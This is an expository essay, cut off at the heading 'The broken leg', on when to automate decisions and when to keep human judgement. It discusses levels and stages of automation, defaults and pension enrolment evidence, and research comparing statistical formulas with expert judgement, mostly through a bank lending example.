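# When to automate decisions and when to preserve human judgement

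## What it means to automate a decision or keep a person in it

To automate a decision is to give a machine some or all of the choosing that a person would otherwise do. Banks do this when they use software to score loan applications, and phone makers do it when they build keyboards that correct a typing mistake before the writer notices it. Anyone who designs such a system has to decide which choices to leave to people, and there is an old disagreement about how. Some people see progress as freeing us from having to think about more and more things, while others believe people should stay at the centre of the systems they work in and live under, and fear that they become passive when they don't. Much of the vocabulary for this argument comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines.

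Take a bank that has to approve or refuse a loan. It could design the decision in four ways:

1. A loan officer reads the application and decides alone.
2. Software proposes an answer, and nothing happens until the officer signs.
3. Software approves and refuses loans by itself while the officer watches a screen and can stop any payment before it leaves.
4. Software decides, pays out and sends the letter, and nobody at the bank looks at the case.

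The first two designs keep a *human in the loop*, so no decision takes effect until a person has made or approved it. The third puts a *human on the loop*. The system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The fourth is *full automation*, in which the system decides and acts on each case with no person involved. Engineers say the human is then out of the loop.

In practice, the difference between "in" and "on" is that when the officer is away, lending stops under the second design but continues under the third.

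The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing class of jobs, such as being on the loop, in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Having a stop button does not guarantee that a person can use it. An officer with two seconds per loan, for example, has too little time to judge whether to step in. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to act effectively. They write that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

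Full automation means that no person decides the individual case, though people still work on the system as a whole. Bainbridge (1983) quotes an observation by Bibby and colleagues that even highly automated electric power networks need people to supervise, adjust, maintain and improve them. Similarly, at a bank that automates loan decisions, someone chose the data, and someone may check each month whether the software has begun to refuse too many sound borrowers. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs before they do harm. A bank can have extensive systemic oversight without any real-time oversight.

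### Degrees of automation

These four designs, and others between them, are more than the usual contrast between "automated" and "manual" allows for. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined underwater vehicles with mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. A computer can take over the repetitive parts of that work, but much of it is different every time. The report proposed a scale of ten levels of automation. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale was meant to counter the popular notion that a system either was automated or was not.

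Later writers have reworded the levels. In the version on PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, a machine carries out the physical operation even at level 1, so a level number can mislead if the version isn't named. The table below condenses the wording in *Automation*, a textbook chapter by Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), and adds the loan office example alongside.

| Level | What the computer does | In the loan office |
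|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The officer reads the file and decides |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, then a narrower set, then a single suggestion | The screen lists every loan the bank sells, or three that fit, or one |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The money leaves once the officer signs |
| 6 | Allows a set time for a veto, then acts | The money leaves at noon unless the officer stops it |
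| 7–9 | Acts, and informs the person always, or on request, or only when its program selects the case | The officer gets a daily list, or can look a loan up, or sees only flagged cases |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nobody at the bank sees the case |

The steps measure different things. From level 2 to level 4, the number of options shrinks. The machine's proposal may be identical at levels 5 and 6, but if the officer doesn't respond, the loan is blocked at level 5 and granted at level 6. From level 7 to level 9, the machine does the same work and only the information that reaches the person varies. So levels 1 to 5 keep a human in the loop, and level 6 puts one on the loop. Full automation begins somewhere above level 6, and exactly where depends on whether an officer who learns of a loan afterwards can still undo it, which the scale leaves out.

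Thinking in levels of automation makes the argument somewhat less heated. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, treats the long dispute over whether pilots and air traffic controllers should "stay in the loop" as a debate about which level to use. When the article was published, autopilots had been flying aircraft for years, while controllers were only starting to get decision aids at levels 2 to 5.

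The scale has drawn criticism. One complaint was that it gave designers no guidance, though according to Sheridan the 1978 report was never meant to. More seriously, the computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) objects that a single line from human control to automation suggests that more of one must mean less of the other, and he thinks designers should seek high levels of both. He has a point, since a loan officer who writes the rule that the software applies, can see why it refused someone and can reverse the result has a good deal of control over a highly automated process. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that models of this family, which are built on theories of how people process information, describe what operators do in complex systems. The levels are a decent vocabulary for describing a design but a poor basis for predicting how people will behave when they work with it.

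### Stages of a decision

A level of automation also means little until we know which part of the task it applies to. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It divides the work into four stages, which correspond roughly to how a person senses something, makes sense of it, decides and responds. A designer can automate any of these stages, each to a different degree.

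In the first stage, the bank's software gathers information, such as the applicant's credit record. In the second, it analyses that information and estimates, say, a 12 per cent chance that the applicant will fail to repay. In the third, it decides whether to lend, and in the fourth, it acts on that decision by releasing the money or sending a refusal.

The step from analysis to choice is easy to miss, because a program can take both in an instant. Hornbæk and colleagues put the difference this way: an automated choice has to assume something about costs and values, whether or not anybody has spelled it out. A little arithmetic shows where the assumption sits. Let *p* be the chance that the applicant fails to repay, *L* the bank's loss if she fails and *G* its gain if she pays. Lending is worthwhile on average when

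(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*, which is the same as *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose a bank's software estimates that a loan applicant has a 12 per cent chance of defaulting. If the bank would gain 1,000 from a repaid loan and lose 9,000 from a default, the cut-off is 10 per cent and the software refuses her. If the bank also counts the harm to good borrowers it turns away, and so values a repaid loan at 2,000, the cut-off rises to about 18 per cent and she gets the loan. Her estimated risk is the same in both cases, so the decision depends on how the bank values each outcome as well as on the data.

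Many real systems automate the early stages heavily and leave the choice to a person. Gaube and colleagues describe a tool that reads head scans for signs of bleeding, marks suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist or emergency doctor then decides what to do. Other systems can automate more of the process. A system that warns pilots of a collision with the ground may only recommend an action, which the pilot can ignore (level 4), or it may take the controls if the pilot fails to act.

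A person who handles the third stage controls only part of the decision. A loan officer who sees only what the software fetched, ranked and highlighted chooses among options that the software has already shaped. If the record omits the applicant's new job, even a careful officer will judge the application on incomplete information.

The level of automation can also change during the work. Hornbæk and colleagues describe a comparison between shared control and horse riding. The rider keeps a loose rein on a familiar path and lets the horse pick its steps, but tightens the rein on difficult ground and directs each movement. Similarly, a driver can choose the destination and let the car keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, then take over that task too when they want to.

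Ten levels, four stages and the chance to switch midway allow many designs. Engineers have looked for general methods of *function allocation*, the division of tasks between people and machines, since at least 1951, when Fitts published a list of what each does better. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, thought that there is no general way to decide what to control by hand and that designers probably have to decide afresh in each context.

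### Four ways to remove a choice

*Removing a choice* means designing a system so that a person no longer makes a decision they used to make, whether or not they could reclaim it. Automation overlaps with removing a choice, but the two are not the same. The US Federal Aviation Administration, in *Automation* (2003), defines automation as a device independently performing a function that a human used to perform. Hornbæk and colleagues cite a wider definition that includes functions a person could conceivably perform and functions the machine performs only in part. Power steering counts as automation under the wider definition, but it doesn't remove a choice, because the driver still decides where to turn and just needs less strength to do it.

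One way to remove a choice is to free people from having to think about it. The right gear for a car varies from moment to moment, but an automatic gearbox selects it, so the driver doesn't have to. In some cars, the driver can override the gearbox with a lever.

A *default*, by contrast, is what happens if a person makes no choice while other options stay open. If the repayment box on the bank's form is preset to five years, an applicant who leaves it alone gets five years, though she could have picked three. Whether this removes her choice in any serious sense depends on whether she noticed the box.

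The bank can also take the choice away from the officer. Suppose the officer's software blocks any loan above 50,000. Whoever set the limit rejected all larger applications in advance, without a machine judging any of them, and the officer cannot approve one even if it deserves an exception.

Alternatively, the bank can replace the officer with a scoring model. Each application still gets its own decision, which a person can question and perhaps *override* (set aside), whereas the fixed limit left no individual decision to question.

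Designers mix these freely. With the veto period at level 6, software decides in the officer's place, and its decision stands by default unless the officer objects. Small differences in design can also determine whether a product automates a decision or leaves it to a person. A spell-checker that underlines a doubtful word leaves the choice to the writer, while one that silently changes the word takes over the choice, even if the writer can change it back. Being unable to get out of a system is a strong objection to the fixed limit but hardly applies to the five-year box.

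### Whose choice it is

The loan example involves two people with different roles. The *operator* is the person who works with the system, here the loan officer. The *decision subject* is the person the system decides about, here the applicant. A third role is the *end user*, the person a system's choices are meant to benefit, such as someone whose phone picks the quickest way home. One person can fill two of these roles. The driver of a car with automatic gears, for example, is both operator and end user. The roles still need to be distinguished, because a good argument about one group may not apply to another at all.

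A bank may take discretion away from a careless loan officer because the officer's mistakes harm applicants. The same reasoning does not justify designing a phone to override its owner's choice of route home, since a bad route mostly affects the owner. Removing that choice requires a further argument that it is right to protect people from themselves.

Arguments that start from the end user also transfer poorly to decisions about other people. Hornbæk and colleagues recount a published debate of 1997 in which Maes defended software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, arguing in part that an agent has information about its user's habits, preferences and interests. Shneiderman replied that people who work the controls directly can predict what will happen and feel in charge. Maes's point is a fair reason to let an agent sort one's own mail, but it gives an applicant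 no reason to welcome the bank's model, which serves the bank's preferences.

An applicant refused by a bank can reasonably want a person to hear her objection. The bank could fully meet this request by having a person hear appeals, while software makes every first decision. Her claim therefore doesn't support an officer who wants to keep making those first decisions.

### What divides the positions

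There are four positions on when to automate a decision and when to keep a person in it, and someone can hold more than one. The first is that attention is scarce, and a good system frees people to think about something else. The second is that people judge badly and inconsistently, so leaving a decision to them harms somebody when a machine or a rule would do better. The third is that people should stay central because systems fail in ways their designers did not foresee, and people who have only watched will not be ready to take over. The fourth is that choosing has a value of its own, which a person can lose even when the machine's decision is good.

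People disagree about when to automate decisions partly because they disagree about facts, such as whether a person who reviews a machine's output catches its mistakes or adds new ones, whether people lose a skill once a machine exercises it for them, and whether they use the attention they save for anything better. Other questions would remain even if all the facts were known. These include how much accuracy a society should give up so that a person hears each case, who should answer for a mistake that no individual made, and whether making one's own choice can be worth more than having a machine make a better one.

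## The case that progress lies in not having to think

People who see progress as freedom from having to think often quote the British mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. In a chapter on mathematical notation in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), he complains that copy-books and eminent speakers tell us to cultivate the habit of thinking about what we are doing. He believes the opposite, and holds that civilization advances by "extending the number of important operations which we can perform without thinking ...".

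In this sentence, Whitehead has in mind a person with a pencil who has learnt a method so well that she no longer thinks about it. The passage doesn't mention machines, but Hales (2024), in *A review of Alfred North Whitehead's "Introduction to Mathematics"*, writes that the sentence foretold the rise of automation, which is a natural way to read it now.

### How notation saves thought

Whitehead's example is the Arabic numeral system. He guesses that nothing in the modern world would have astonished a Greek mathematician more than learning that much of the population of Western Europe could divide large numbers. People could do this because they had better symbols and schools that drilled them in using them, not because they had become cleverer.

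Multiplication shows where the saving comes from. To multiply 47 by 36, a schoolchild writes:

```
    47
  × 36
  ----
   282
  1410
  ----
  1692
```

Someone multiplying 47 by 36 on paper starts by multiplying 47 by 6, which takes two entries from the times table and one carried digit. She does the same with the 3, moves that row one place to the left because the 3 stands for thirty, and adds the columns. She never has to hold a number larger than 42 in her head. She also doesn't have to remember how much each digit is worth, because its position on the page records that.

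In Roman numerals the same multiplication is XLVII × XXXVI. A symbol's value doesn't depend on its column, so the clerk can't multiply column by column. One method is to write forty-seven out in full as XXXXVII and multiply each of its seven symbols by each of the five in XXXVI. That gives 35 products: twelve Cs, seven Ls, ten Xs, one XXV, three Vs and two Is. The clerk then has to trade these for larger symbols, two Ls for a C and ten Cs for an M, until he reaches MDCXCII.

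A patient clerk could also learn to multiply Roman numerals by rote, and Romans avoided much of the trouble by moving counters on a board. So for multiplication, the difference between Roman and Arabic numerals is one of degree. Whitehead makes a stronger claim about division, saying that even with whole numbers it once required the highest mathematical faculties.

Whitehead finds a purer case in algebra. Anyone can see at a glance that *x* + *y* = *y* + *x*. In words, the same law is a long sentence about adding a second number to a first and the first to the second, and the reader has to stop to work it out. With symbols, he says, we can make steps in reasoning "almost mechanically by the eye" that would otherwise need the higher faculties of the brain.

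Whitehead then compares thought to a cavalry charge. An army can make only a few, each needs fresh horses, and the general should save them for decisive moments. On this argument, a good method gives the right result without thought, and its user applies the thought she has saved to something no method covers. Whitehead states the second point outright when he writes that notation frees the brain "to concentrate on more advanced problems".

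The history of zero supports both of his claims. He thinks the people who introduced the symbol very likely had no clear idea of zero as a number. They wanted a mark to fill an empty column, so that 50 would not look like 5. Mathematicians treated the mark as a number only later, and then found they could write every equation with 0 on its right-hand side, which let them see which equations shared a form. On this account, people found the symbol useful before they understood it, and using it led them to ideas they would not otherwise have had.

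Whitehead still thought understanding mattered. Early in the book he says that nobody can feel the rhythm of Milton while still spelling out the words, but he adds that attending only to technique and leaving out general ideas is just as much an error, which he calls "the road to pedantry".

### From symbols to prices

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) extended Whitehead's point from mathematics to economics. He asked how an economy can use knowledge that no single person has. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which house has just come up for sale. Hayek doubted that any central planner could collect such facts in time, and statistics would average away the details that mattered.

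Yet the person on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek argues that prices tell him enough. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for tin, its price rises. A manufacturer who buys tin then has a reason to use less of it, whether or not he knows which of the two happened. Some buyers switch to substitutes, whose prices also rise, so people who have never thought about tin adjust as well. Hayek says that tens of thousands of people move in the right direction, though perhaps only a handful know the cause.

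Hayek quotes Whitehead and goes further. He argues that we constantly use formulas, symbols and rules "whose meaning we do not understand", and so benefit from knowledge we do not have ourselves. He includes language and most of our cultural inheritance among them. A schoolchild who multiplies by a learned method relies on reasoning that somebody once did and that she could do again, but nobody ever worked out the price of tin from the facts behind it.

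Hayek's argument supports automation less than the quotation suggests. Because tin has a price, a manufacturer doesn't have to find out why it is scarce, but he still decides whether to buy it. Hayek insists on leaving that decision to the manufacturer because he knows things about his own factory that nobody else does. In Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages of a decision, the market does much of the information gathering and analysis, and a person makes the choice. A firm whose head office applies one rule to a million customers looks more like Hayek's central planner than his market.

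He also gives a reason for trusting rules we do not understand. He says we built our institutions on habits that had already "proved successful in their own sphere". A long record of use justifies this trust, and new software has no such record.

### Choosing not to choose

Hayek was defending something nobody designed, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned the same idea into advice for designers in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014), which he made into a book of the same title in 2015. Sunstein argues that some people do not want to be asked what they want. This challenges the usual view, which sets choice against paternalism and holds that an institution should respect people by asking them.

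*Requiring choice is a form of paternalism* (Sunstein, 2017) describes an employer with three options for health insurance. It can enrol new staff automatically, let them sign up if they like, or refuse to let them start work until they have picked a plan or turned insurance down. The last option can go against what staff want, although it looks the most respectful. An employee may think she would choose badly, be very busy, or find the subject painful, and be glad to leave it to a specialist. She has then chosen to let someone else decide. If the employer makes her fill in the form because choosing is good for her, it is being paternalistic, since it overrides that choice for her own good.

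The two standard objections to paternalism then count in her favour. The first is that people know their own interests best, which Sunstein takes from John Stuart Mill. If so, she may also know best whether this decision is worth her time. The second is that people have a right to run their own lives, even badly, and that includes deciding what to attend to. Sunstein would often prefer "simplified active choosing", in which the employer asks people to choose but lets them opt for the default.

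He makes the verdict in each case depend largely on two things, the cost of deciding and the cost of mistakes. Let *C* be what it costs a person to choose, in time and worry, *S* the average loss from her own mistakes, and *D* the average loss from a default that does not quite fit her. She does better to leave the choice alone when

*C* + *S* > *D*.

If picking a pension plan would cost an employee 200 in time and an average of 300 in mistakes, a default that costs her 400 is the better deal. For a colleague with heavy debts, the same default might cost 900, and he should choose for himself. One default can't suit them both, so it matters a great deal whether he notices that this one doesn't suit him.

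Sunstein admits that deciding not to choose can be a mistake. A person may not know how bad the default is, or may give too much weight to the effort of learning about it today and too little to the benefit over thirty years. But he sees no reason to expect people's decisions not to choose to go wrong more often than their other decisions, and he cites evidence that people overestimate what they gain from having more options.

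The argument has a gap, though, because Sunstein applies it both to people who choose not to choose and to those who "would do so if they were asked". Someone who pays an adviser to pick her investments has clearly delegated the decision, but someone who never read the form has not. An institution that says she would have agreed is guessing, and it may benefit from assuming so.

His argument also applies only to end users. If a bank, for the applicant's sake, makes a tired loan officer keep deciding, it isn't being paternalistic towards the officer.

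### The evidence from pension defaults

Economists have measured what happens when people no longer have to choose, most closely in workplace pensions. Many employers in the United States offer a 401(k) plan, into which employees pay part of their wages and the employer often adds a matching sum.

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large American company that changed the default for its retirement savings plan. New staff had previously had to sign up. After the change, the company enrolled them unless they opted out, putting 3 per cent of their pay into a low-risk money market fund. The plan's financial terms stayed the same, so staff hired before and after the change faced the same incentives under different defaults. By mid-1999, 49 per cent of those hired in the year before the change had joined, compared with 86 per cent of those hired in the year after it,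 who had had less time to join.

That is a very large effect for a change in what happens when somebody does nothing. But many of the new staff also stayed at the default contribution rate and in the default fund, a combination that few earlier employees had picked. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice. The distinction matters a good deal for Sunstein, because only an employee who treats the default as advice has trusted someone to choose for her, and the company's records don't distinguish her from one who hasn't got round to the form.

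*For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) followed three firms and found that, on average, the low default contribution rate roughly cancelled the gain from higher participation. Automatic enrolment raised saving among people who would otherwise have saved nothing, but others who might have saved more settled at the default.

People who face no default are also less passive than the first comparison suggests. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, charts plan membership among workers hired before their employer introduced automatic enrolment. About 25 per cent belonged to the plan after a month, and about 80 per cent did by the twentieth month. For many of them, a default would have changed only when they joined.

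*Smaller than We Thought*, by Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), gives the most thorough accounting. They studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation (the contribution rate rises over time unless the employee objects), or both between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at employees who stayed, but Choi and colleagues also counted those who left, and subtracted what leavers forfeited or withdrew. To estimate the long-run effect, they assumed that leavers would behave the same way at a similar employer.

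| What the firms introduced | Long-run rise in saving, as a share of income |
|---|---|
| Automatic enrolment alone | 0.6% |
| Automatic escalation, where enrolment was already automatic | 0.2% |
| Both together | 0.8% |

The rise averaged 0.6 per cent of income across the nine firms. This fuller estimate is 77 per cent smaller than the 2.6 per cent found by simply projecting from people's first year.

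Employees who had no default raised their contributions over the years and closed much of the gap with those who had one. Across 21 firms, only 43 per cent of employees with automatic escalation accepted the first increase, and 29 per cent accepted the third. Many employees left before they had worked long enough to keep the employer's contributions. Employees who left cashed out 42 per cent of the money in their accounts.

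Choi and colleagues say that nine firms is a small sample, and American workers change jobs often and can withdraw their savings when they do. When the researchers assumed the higher rate of acceptance of escalation reported by one large pension administrator, the combined effect of both policies rose to 1.1 per cent of income. It seems safe to say that defaults change what people do at the moment of choice far more than they change how much people end up with. The employer made joining automatic but left the employee several later decisions, including whether to spend the money when she changed jobs. Choi and colleagues suggest automating more of these decisions, for instance by carrying a worker's contribution rate over to her next employer. But people who keep undoing a default may not want it.

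Pension records also cannot show what employees did with the attention they saved, so the second half of Whitehead's argument goes untested here.

### Choice overload and decision fatigue

Popular versions of the argument add that choosing harms people. They cite choice overload, the claim that too many options make people less likely to choose, or less happy with what they get. The most famous evidence for it is a supermarket experiment in *When Choice Is Demotivating* (Iyengar and Lepper, 2000). About 30 per cent of shoppers who stopped at a table with 6 jams bought one, compared with 3 per cent of those who stopped at a table with 24.

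Choice overload has not held up as a general rule. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) pooled 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost exactly zero, with wide variation between studies. *Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) found that much of this variation followed a pattern, with more options tending to hurt when they were hard to compare, when the task was difficult, or when people did not know what they wanted. Pension choices fit these conditions better than jam choices do.

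The evidence is weaker for decision fatigue, the idea that each decision leaves a person less able to make the next one well. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) reported that Israeli parole boards granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and that the rate recovered after a meal break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that year that the order of cases was not random, since prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last before a break.

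The theory behind decision fatigue, which psychologists call ego depletion, holds that acts of self-control draw on a limited store. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) tested it in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people, and Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) in 36 laboratories with 3,531. Both found effects close to zero. Neither test asked people to make long runs of choices, so a day of hard decisions may still wear people out, but there is much less evidence for this than its fame suggests.

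Whitehead's case doesn't depend on either claim, because an hour spent comparing pension funds can't be spent on anything else, whether or not the work is tiring.

### When the user cannot do the reasoning

A bigger difficulty is that people can redo the thinking that notation lets them skip, which isn't true of most automated decisions. Anyone who doubts that 47 × 36 is 1,692 can add up 36 forty-sevens. An applicant whom a bank's software has refused usually can't redo the reasoning, and often the loan officer can't either. Multiplication also has a right answer that everyone accepts, whereas the refusal depends partly on how much the bank values making a good loan compared with avoiding a bad one.

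Many adults can do long multiplication correctly but could not explain why the second row shifts to the left. They rely on a rule they took on trust at school. But they and millions of others can test that rule independently, so a faulty one would soon be discovered.

Whitehead also does not say which operations need no thought. He speaks of *important* operations, so he plainly does not mean only the trivial ones. His own chapter includes an example of a habit that fails. Mathematicians write *xy* for *x* × *y*, which works until they put in 2 for *x* and 3 for *y*, when it would give them 23. Somebody has to notice the problem and bring back the multiplication sign, and a person who knows what *xy* means will do so. It is an open question whether people who rely on a machine keep that kind of skill, and Whitehead's sentence rests on the assumption that they do.

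Whitehead does not say who should decide when thought is needed. In his comparison of thinking to cavalry charges, the general who commands the horses also decides when to charge. Mathematical notation works in roughly the same way, since the mathematician can slow down and think whenever she likes. But a bank's customer has no such control over the bank's software. Who should decide what a system automates is a separate question from whether automation saves thought.

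Defenders of the view have a good reply to the complaint about understanding. They can argue that specialisation has always meant relying on what one does not understand. In a later book, *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek cites Whitehead's page again and suggests that civilization begins when people can profit from knowledge they do not have. If people could rely only on decisions they could reconstruct, they would have to give up most of modern life, including taking pills whose chemistry they could not follow and crossing bridges without checking the calculations.

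I think this reply defeats the simple objection.

A decision may be acceptable even if a person does not understand it. But patients who take a pill and passengers who cross a bridge rely on more than trust, because some chemist understands the pill and everybody hears about it if the bridge falls down. There may be nobody who can explain why a lending model refused a particular applicant, and its mistakes can be hard to see. A bank can count the borrowers who failed to repay, but it seldom learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so a model that refuses many sound applicants may still have an excellent repayment record.

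## The case for taking decisions away from people who err

Whitehead's argument rests on what a person gains when she no longer has to decide, but another argument for automation rests on the harm her bad decisions do to others. If a parole board misjudges who can safely go home, or a hospital misjudges who needs extra care, the mistake harms a victim or a patient. Where following a rule would lead to fewer mistakes, leaving the choice to an expert results in avoidable deaths, wasted money or unfair treatment.

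### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl put this claim into a testable form. He compared two ways of making a forecast from facts about a person. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) calls them clinical and mechanical. In the clinical method, someone thinks the facts over informally and perhaps discusses them with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation combines the facts, so anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer.

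The earliest comparison Meehl found came from Illinois in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 1,000 parole cases, scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as his age, his offence and whether he had held a job, and added up the scores. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five did. When two prison psychiatrists predicted which men would fail on parole, one was right 30 per cent of the time and the other 51 per cent. Recht gives 51 per cent for Burgess's formula on the same task, but *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (Pollock) quotes Meehl's figure of 69 per cent. The psychiatrists could also set men aside as doubtful, whereas the formula had to make a prediction for every man.

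In a study of 162 new students at the University of Minnesota, counsellors forecast first-term grades from an interview, a long personal record and a stack of test results. A clerk forecast the same grades by putting two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. Although the counsellors had more information, their forecasts were only about as accurate as the clerk's.

Meehl counted 16 to 20 studies comparing a formula's predictions with an expert's, and in all but one the formula did about as well or better. He was cautious about these results because nearly all the studies dealt with success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and he often could not tell how skilled the clinicians were.

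Later evidence has mostly supported him. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate on average than experts' predictions. Recht reports that the formula was substantially better in 46 per cent of the 136 comparisons, the expert was substantially better in fewer than 6 per cent, and the two were roughly level in the rest.

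Formulas and experts performed about equally well in almost half the comparisons, so "formulas beat experts" overstates the result. Even when they perform equally well, the formula is the better choice if it costs less to run. The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue that experts should sometimes follow the result of a formula that "a smart 8-year-old could solve".

### Why a crude formula is enough

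Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that a formula hardly needs exact weights to beat human judgement. He tried formulas that gave every fact equal weight and others with weights picked at random. In both, each fact counted in the right direction (better grades always raised the forecast). The table gives the correlation between forecast and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.

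| What was predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| How professors later rated Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The last of the human figures rests on only 23 students, but the pattern holds in every row. Dawes describes a similar result in bank lending, where 43 loan officers tried to identify which 30 of 60 firms had gone bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly. Ranking the firms by the ratio of their assets to their liabilities gave 80 per cent, and only nine officers did better.

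Exact weights matter little because formulas that weight the same facts in the same direction tend to give similar results. If one formula counts the first of two uncorrelated facts twice as heavily as the second, and another does the reverse, their results still correlate at 0.80.

Dawes thinks experts are still useful because people are good at knowing what to look for, even though they are bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival, but it relied on someone knowing which features to record.

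People also combine the same information differently from one day to the next. In an invented example, two loan officers score applicants out of 10 for income and for repayment record, and approve anyone whose weighted average is at least 6. Applicant P scores 8 for income and 4 for repayment record, and applicant Q scores 4 and 8.

| Who decides | Weight on income | P's result | Q's result |
|---|---|---|---|
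| Officer A, Monday | 60% | 6.4, approved | 5.6, refused |
| Officer A, Thursday | 40% | 5.6, refused | 6.4, approved |
| Officer B, Monday | 30% | 5.2, refused | 6.8, approved |
| Officer B, Thursday | 50% | 6.0, approved | 6.0, approved |
| Formula, any day | 50% | 6.0, approved | 6.0, approved |

Officer A has no settled preference between income and repayment record. On average over the week, she gives them equal weight, as the formula does, but each day she refuses somebody whom her own average policy would accept. Officer B favours repayment record but is also inconsistent.

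If A's average policy is sound, a formula that copies it will beat her. Psychologists have built such formulas by working out statistically how a judge weighs facts and then applying those weights consistently. In one study Dawes cites, the formulas beat 26 of the 29 clinical psychologists they copied. But a formula also copies the flaws in a policy. If income is in fact a poor predictor of repayment, the formula in the table will make the same mistake every day.

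### The cost of inconsistency

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) generalise this point in *Noise*, which defines *noise* as unwanted variation in judgements of the same case and *bias* as the average error. At an insurance company, executives guessed that two underwriters pricing the same risk would differ by about 10 per cent. The median difference was 55 per cent, equivalent to one quoting 9,500 dollars and the other 16,700. Errors in both directions hurt the company, because it loses the customer when the price is too high and loses money when it is too low.

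The two kinds of error add up in a simple way if large errors count for more than small ones:

average squared error = bias² + noise².

Suppose a loan applicant's true risk of default is 12 per cent. An officer estimates it at 8 per cent on one day and 20 per cent on another, so her errors are −4 and +8 points. Her bias, or average error, is only 2 points, but her average squared error is 40, of which 36 comes from noise, the variation between her estimates. A formula that always estimates this applicant's risk at 15 per cent has a larger bias, 3 points, but an average squared error of only 9.

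Noise is also unfair, because a defendant can get extra years in prison just for being sent to one courtroom rather than another. Kahneman and colleagues discuss a study in which 208 American federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical defendants. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random typically differed by more than three years. Roughly half the variation came from some judges being harsher overall than others, and the rest came from judges reacting differently to particular cases.

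Taking decisions away from people is only one way to reduce their errors. Averaging several people's independent judgements of a case divides the noise by the square root of the number of judges, so four judges halve it. This takes four times as much work and doesn't reduce any bias the judges share. A single formula removes the noise with little work, but it applies the same bias to everybody, whereas the errors of a hundred officers at least differ.

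### Designing the error out

Safety engineers reach a similar conclusion without asking who judges best. They assume that everyone slips eventually. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health ranks protective measures in a *hierarchy of controls*, with the most reliable at the top. For a factory press that can crush a hand, they might be:

1. Elimination: buy the part ready-made and get rid of the press.
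2. Substitution: use a process with less force.
3. Engineering controls: fit a guard that stops the press when it opens.
4. Administrative controls: train the workers and put up warning signs.
5. Protective equipment: issue gloves.

The measures at the top keep working when a worker is tired or has not read the sign, whereas those at the bottom depend on her acting correctly every time. The Japanese engineer Shigeo Shingo applied the same thinking to manufacturing. His *poka-yoke*, or mistake-proofing, uses devices that prevent a slip or make it obvious at once. A household example is a microwave oven that can't run with its door open.

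Doctors inject the cancer drug vincristine into a vein, and it nearly always kills if it goes into the fluid around the spine. Syringes of the drug carried warning labels, but staff still occasionally injected it there. In 2007 the World Health Organization advised hospitals to supply vincristine diluted in small infusion bags instead, because nobody is likely to connect a bag to a spinal needle.

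The argument from error is most convincing here, because no patient ever needs vincristine in the spine. A device that blocks the injection takes away nothing of value. For most decisions, a block would also rule out some good choices. A bank that blocks all loans above 50,000 prevents some bad loans and some good ones, and it can't tell how many of each without looking at cases. The hierarchy supports removing a choice when one option is always wrong, but it offers much less guidance when the right option varies from person to person.

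### The broken leg

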